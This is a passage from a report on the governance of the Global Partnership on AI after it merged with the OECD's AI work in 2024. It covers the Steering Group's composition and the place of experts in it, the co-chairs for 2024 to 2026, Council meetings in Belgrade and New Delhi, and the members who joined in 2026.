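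| Chairs | One government official and the elected MEG chair | The country or countries chairing the Plenary |
| Meetings | Twice a year | About once a month |
| Decisions | Developed the work plan and made a few decisions itself | None; prepares proposals for the Plenary |
| Voting | Two-thirds majority if a participant objected | No votes |
| Experts' place | Half the seats and half the votes | Can take part and propose projects |
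| Who appoints the members | The Executive Council appointed the governments that were not Council chairs; the experts elected the MEG chair | The Plenary designates the group every year |

The old committee's expert members could block a proposal if they voted together. Experts have no such power in the Steering Group, and they can't chair it, because the Plenary chooses its chairs from the member countries and the EU. The 2022 rules reserved a seat for an emerging or developing country, but the concept note does not.

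The co-chairs of the expert working groups now sit in the Steering Group and observe the Plenary, as do the support centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community also send representatives to both bodies. Four umbrella organisations usually represent these interests at the OECD, which describes them as participants in its own AI working party.

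Scientists had a reserved seat on the committee and made up more than half of the MEG, but none of the four umbrella organisations is specifically for them. The Internet Technical Advisory Committee, which represents the technical community, has a narrower focus. Researchers therefore depend mainly on the working groups and the support centres.

The concept note makes a reasonable case for this design. Experts are present at every level, including the Plenary, where decisions are made. They may also hear about proposals earlier, because the Steering Group meets much more often than the committee did.

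The pool of experts also grew when GPAI merged the MEG with ONE AI, the OECD's informal network of AI experts. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* puts the combined community at over 500 people. The MEG had about 150 members, so they are probably a minority of the new group. Experts no longer have fixed terms, and governments can also nominate national AI institutes to help develop projects and put them into use.

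The merged community does not appear to have an elected leader like the MEG chair. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), the Secretariat nominates the co-chairs of each expert group, and they are chosen after consultation with member countries and, where appropriate, other experts. The guidelines were written for the OECD's network in July 2024, so the merged groups may since have adopted other rules. If the guidelines still apply, the experts' representatives in the Steering Group owe their position largely to the Secretariat.

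Governments also have more control over who becomes an expert. In 2021, people could nominate themselves. Under the concept note, member governments nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions and gender.

The working groups' co-chairs may not keep their current place in the Steering Group, because the concept note allows GPAI to adjust their participation as the groups change. The OECD's public description of the Steering Group mentions governments, business, civil society and the support centres, but not the working groups' co-chairs, the trade unions or the technical community. The list may just be abridged, since the same page refers readers to the concept note for details.

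### The first Steering Group

Going by the concept note, the Steering Group had sixteen government members in late 2024, counting the EU. It combined the five governments on the old committee with the fourteen members of the Bureau that led AIGO, the OECD's working party of national AI officials. Three countries belonged to both.

| Where they came from | Members |
|---|---|
| Steering Committee only | India, Serbia |
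| Both bodies | Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
| AIGO Bureau only | Canada, Colombia, European Union, Germany, Israel, Korea, Mexico, Slovak Republic, Slovenia, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| Support centres | CEIMIA (Montreal), Inria (Paris), NICT (Tokyo) |
| GPAI working groups | Co-chairs for responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation |
| ONE AI groups | Co-chairs for data and privacy, the AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, AI incidents, and compute and climate |

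Fourteen of the sixteen came from the OECD's side, including the three on both lists. India and Serbia were the only non-OECD countries. France, which had helped found GPAI, was not among the governments, although its support centre had a place.

The concept note does not give the number of co-chairs. If each of the ten groups had two, the Steering Group would have had 39 participants, more than three times as many as the committee, with 23 from the expert side. Experts may therefore have outnumbered governments, but this gave them no formal advantage because the group did not vote. The arrangements for 2024 do not mention the stakeholder bodies, though the general rules include them.

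Francesca Rossi of IBM and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were likely participants in the Steering Group. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (DeMello, 2024) reported that they chaired a meeting of the AI futures group around the time of the first Plenary. If they were the futures group's regular co-chairs, both were entitled to a place in the Steering Group.

The Plenary was due to choose the 2025 group at its first meeting, and then a new group at the end of each year. No list of members for 2025 or 2026 has been found, so it is unclear whether the sixteen governments stayed on.

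### The chairs since July 2024

| Period | Co-chairs | Known representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2024 | India and the Slovak Republic | Jitin Prasada (India) |
| 2025 | Serbia and the Slovak Republic | Jelena Begović (Serbia), Ivan Ivančin (Slovak Republic) |
| 2026 | Singapore and Korea | Josephine Teo (Singapore), Bae Kyunghoon (Korea) |
| 2027 | No announcement found by early December 2026 | Not known |

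For the rest of 2024, the concept note paired India, GPAI's Lead Chair, with the Slovak Republic, the chair of AIGO, as heads of the two organisations' governing bodies. Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, had chaired the ministers' meeting in New Delhi on 3 July, according to Rediff Money's *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision* (2024).

The first Plenary took place in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024. India and the Slovak Republic were due to chair it, but the available accounts do not name the officials who presided.

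Three weeks later, Begović, Serbia's science minister, chaired the Council's meeting in Belgrade. GPAI's Belgrade declaration (2024) opens by describing Serbia and the Slovak Republic as GPAI's co-chairs, even though India's term had not ended. The transitional rules explain most of this. India and the Slovak Republic were to co-chair the Plenary until the end of the year, but Serbia was to chair the Council's meeting in the last quarter. In November, the Plenary was also due to choose Serbia's co-chair for 2025, so both co-chairs for 2025 were known by the time of the summit.

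Other documents from Belgrade support this reading. GPAI's (2024) record of the Council meeting lists Serbia and the Slovak Republic as "2025 GPAI co-Chair" and India as the 2024 chair. A speaker in OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) thanked Serbia as "incoming co-Chair" and identified India and the Slovak Republic as the current co-chairs. The ministers apparently used the new co-chairs' titles a few weeks early.

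GPAI's earlier practice probably added to the confusion. Its chairs used to change at the annual summit, and in the July declaration, published by the Press Information Bureau (2024), ministers welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair "for 2024-25". The new rules replaced the single Lead Chair with co-chairs who serve for a calendar year. The Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* still uses the old title, calling Serbia the lead chair for 2025.

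The Belgrade meeting also showed how consensus worked. One participant suggested that the declaration mention UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but members did not all agree, and Begović kept to the text they had negotiated. Another delegation supported the declaration but needed time for internal approval, so the Council agreed to treat the text as adopted only when every delegation had finished its procedures. The declaration still carries the date of the meeting. The ministers also confirmed that the organisation's official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

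The heads of the three support centres, Yuko Harayama from Tokyo, Sophie Fallaha from Montreal and Aurélie Simard from Paris, gave the experts' update in Belgrade. Karine Perset of the OECD then presented the outline of the 2025 work plan for the Secretariat. The AI Standards Hub describes her in an undated profile as acting head of the OECD division that oversees GPAI. The meeting record lists no presentation by a working group co-chair.

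### Did the Council meet in Bratislava?

Ministers left Belgrade expecting to meet next in Bratislava at the end of 2025. By May 2025, Slovakia had told other EU governments that the summit would include a ministerial Council and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025).

The Council meeting probably did not take place. Slovakia held an AI forum in Bratislava from 24 to 26 November, but Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists the forum's three events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. Ščepánová (2025) reported in *BratislavAI Forum 2025* that Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised the forum, but did not mention GPAI.

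OECD's *GPAI Declarations* includes no declaration from 2025. A meeting could still have taken place that year, because the page also omits the February 2026 Council, which ended with a co-chairs' statement instead of a declaration. But in that statement, GPAI (2026) cited the Belgrade declaration as the guide for its work and did not mention Bratislava. No official cancellation or explanation has been found. The GPAI meeting could have been dropped, postponed or merged into the wider forum without a separate record.

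Ministers did meet under GPAI's name earlier that year. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers, heads of state* describes a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris, hosted by France with Serbia and Slovakia. The article is undated, but the hosts and the presence of Justin Trudeau as Canada's prime minister suggest the meeting took place at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. It brought together ministers from GPAI, the OECD and the EU, a broader group than a normal Council meeting. It was probably not the formal annual meeting, since GPAI had already assigned that to Bratislava.

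### New Delhi, February 2026

The next confirmed Council meeting was on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, more than 14 months after Belgrade. The concept note allowed members to change how often the Council met, so the gap did not necessarily break the rules. Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, and Bae, Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, co-chaired the meeting. IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) confirms that their countries became co-chairs that year.

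India's IT ministry hosted the meeting alongside the country's AI Impact Summit. Under the concept note, the co-chairs would normally have hosted it. The ministers discussed work on AI agents, a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI, and new data on computing capacity and investment. They also heard from the three support centres about pilot projects and work with young people.

Each pair of co-chairs so far has included one OECD member and one country from outside it. The non-OECD co-chairs have been India, Serbia and Singapore, all GPAI members before the integration, and their partners have been the Slovak Republic, twice, and Korea. The concept note does not require this balance, and the first pair was simply the two existing chairs. Even so, non-OECD countries have held half the co-chair posts despite being a minority of members. The Plenary should choose the 2027 chair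 or co-chairs at its last meeting of 2026.

### Members in 2026

The integrated partnership started with 44 member countries. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. In July, GPAI had 46 member countries plus the European Union, and the OECD still gave the total as 46 in September. This is far below the 65 members in the plan that Firstpost reported.

A new member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays the annual fee. Every existing member must agree to admit it, and it then exchanges formal letters with the OECD.

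In *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Malta's economy ministry presents membership as recognition of the country's digital regulator, whose chief executive promises to contribute Maltese expertise. Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). The head of its AI authority said it wanted to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. GPAI's Council statement welcomes both countries but does not explain how members judged their applications against the three conditions.
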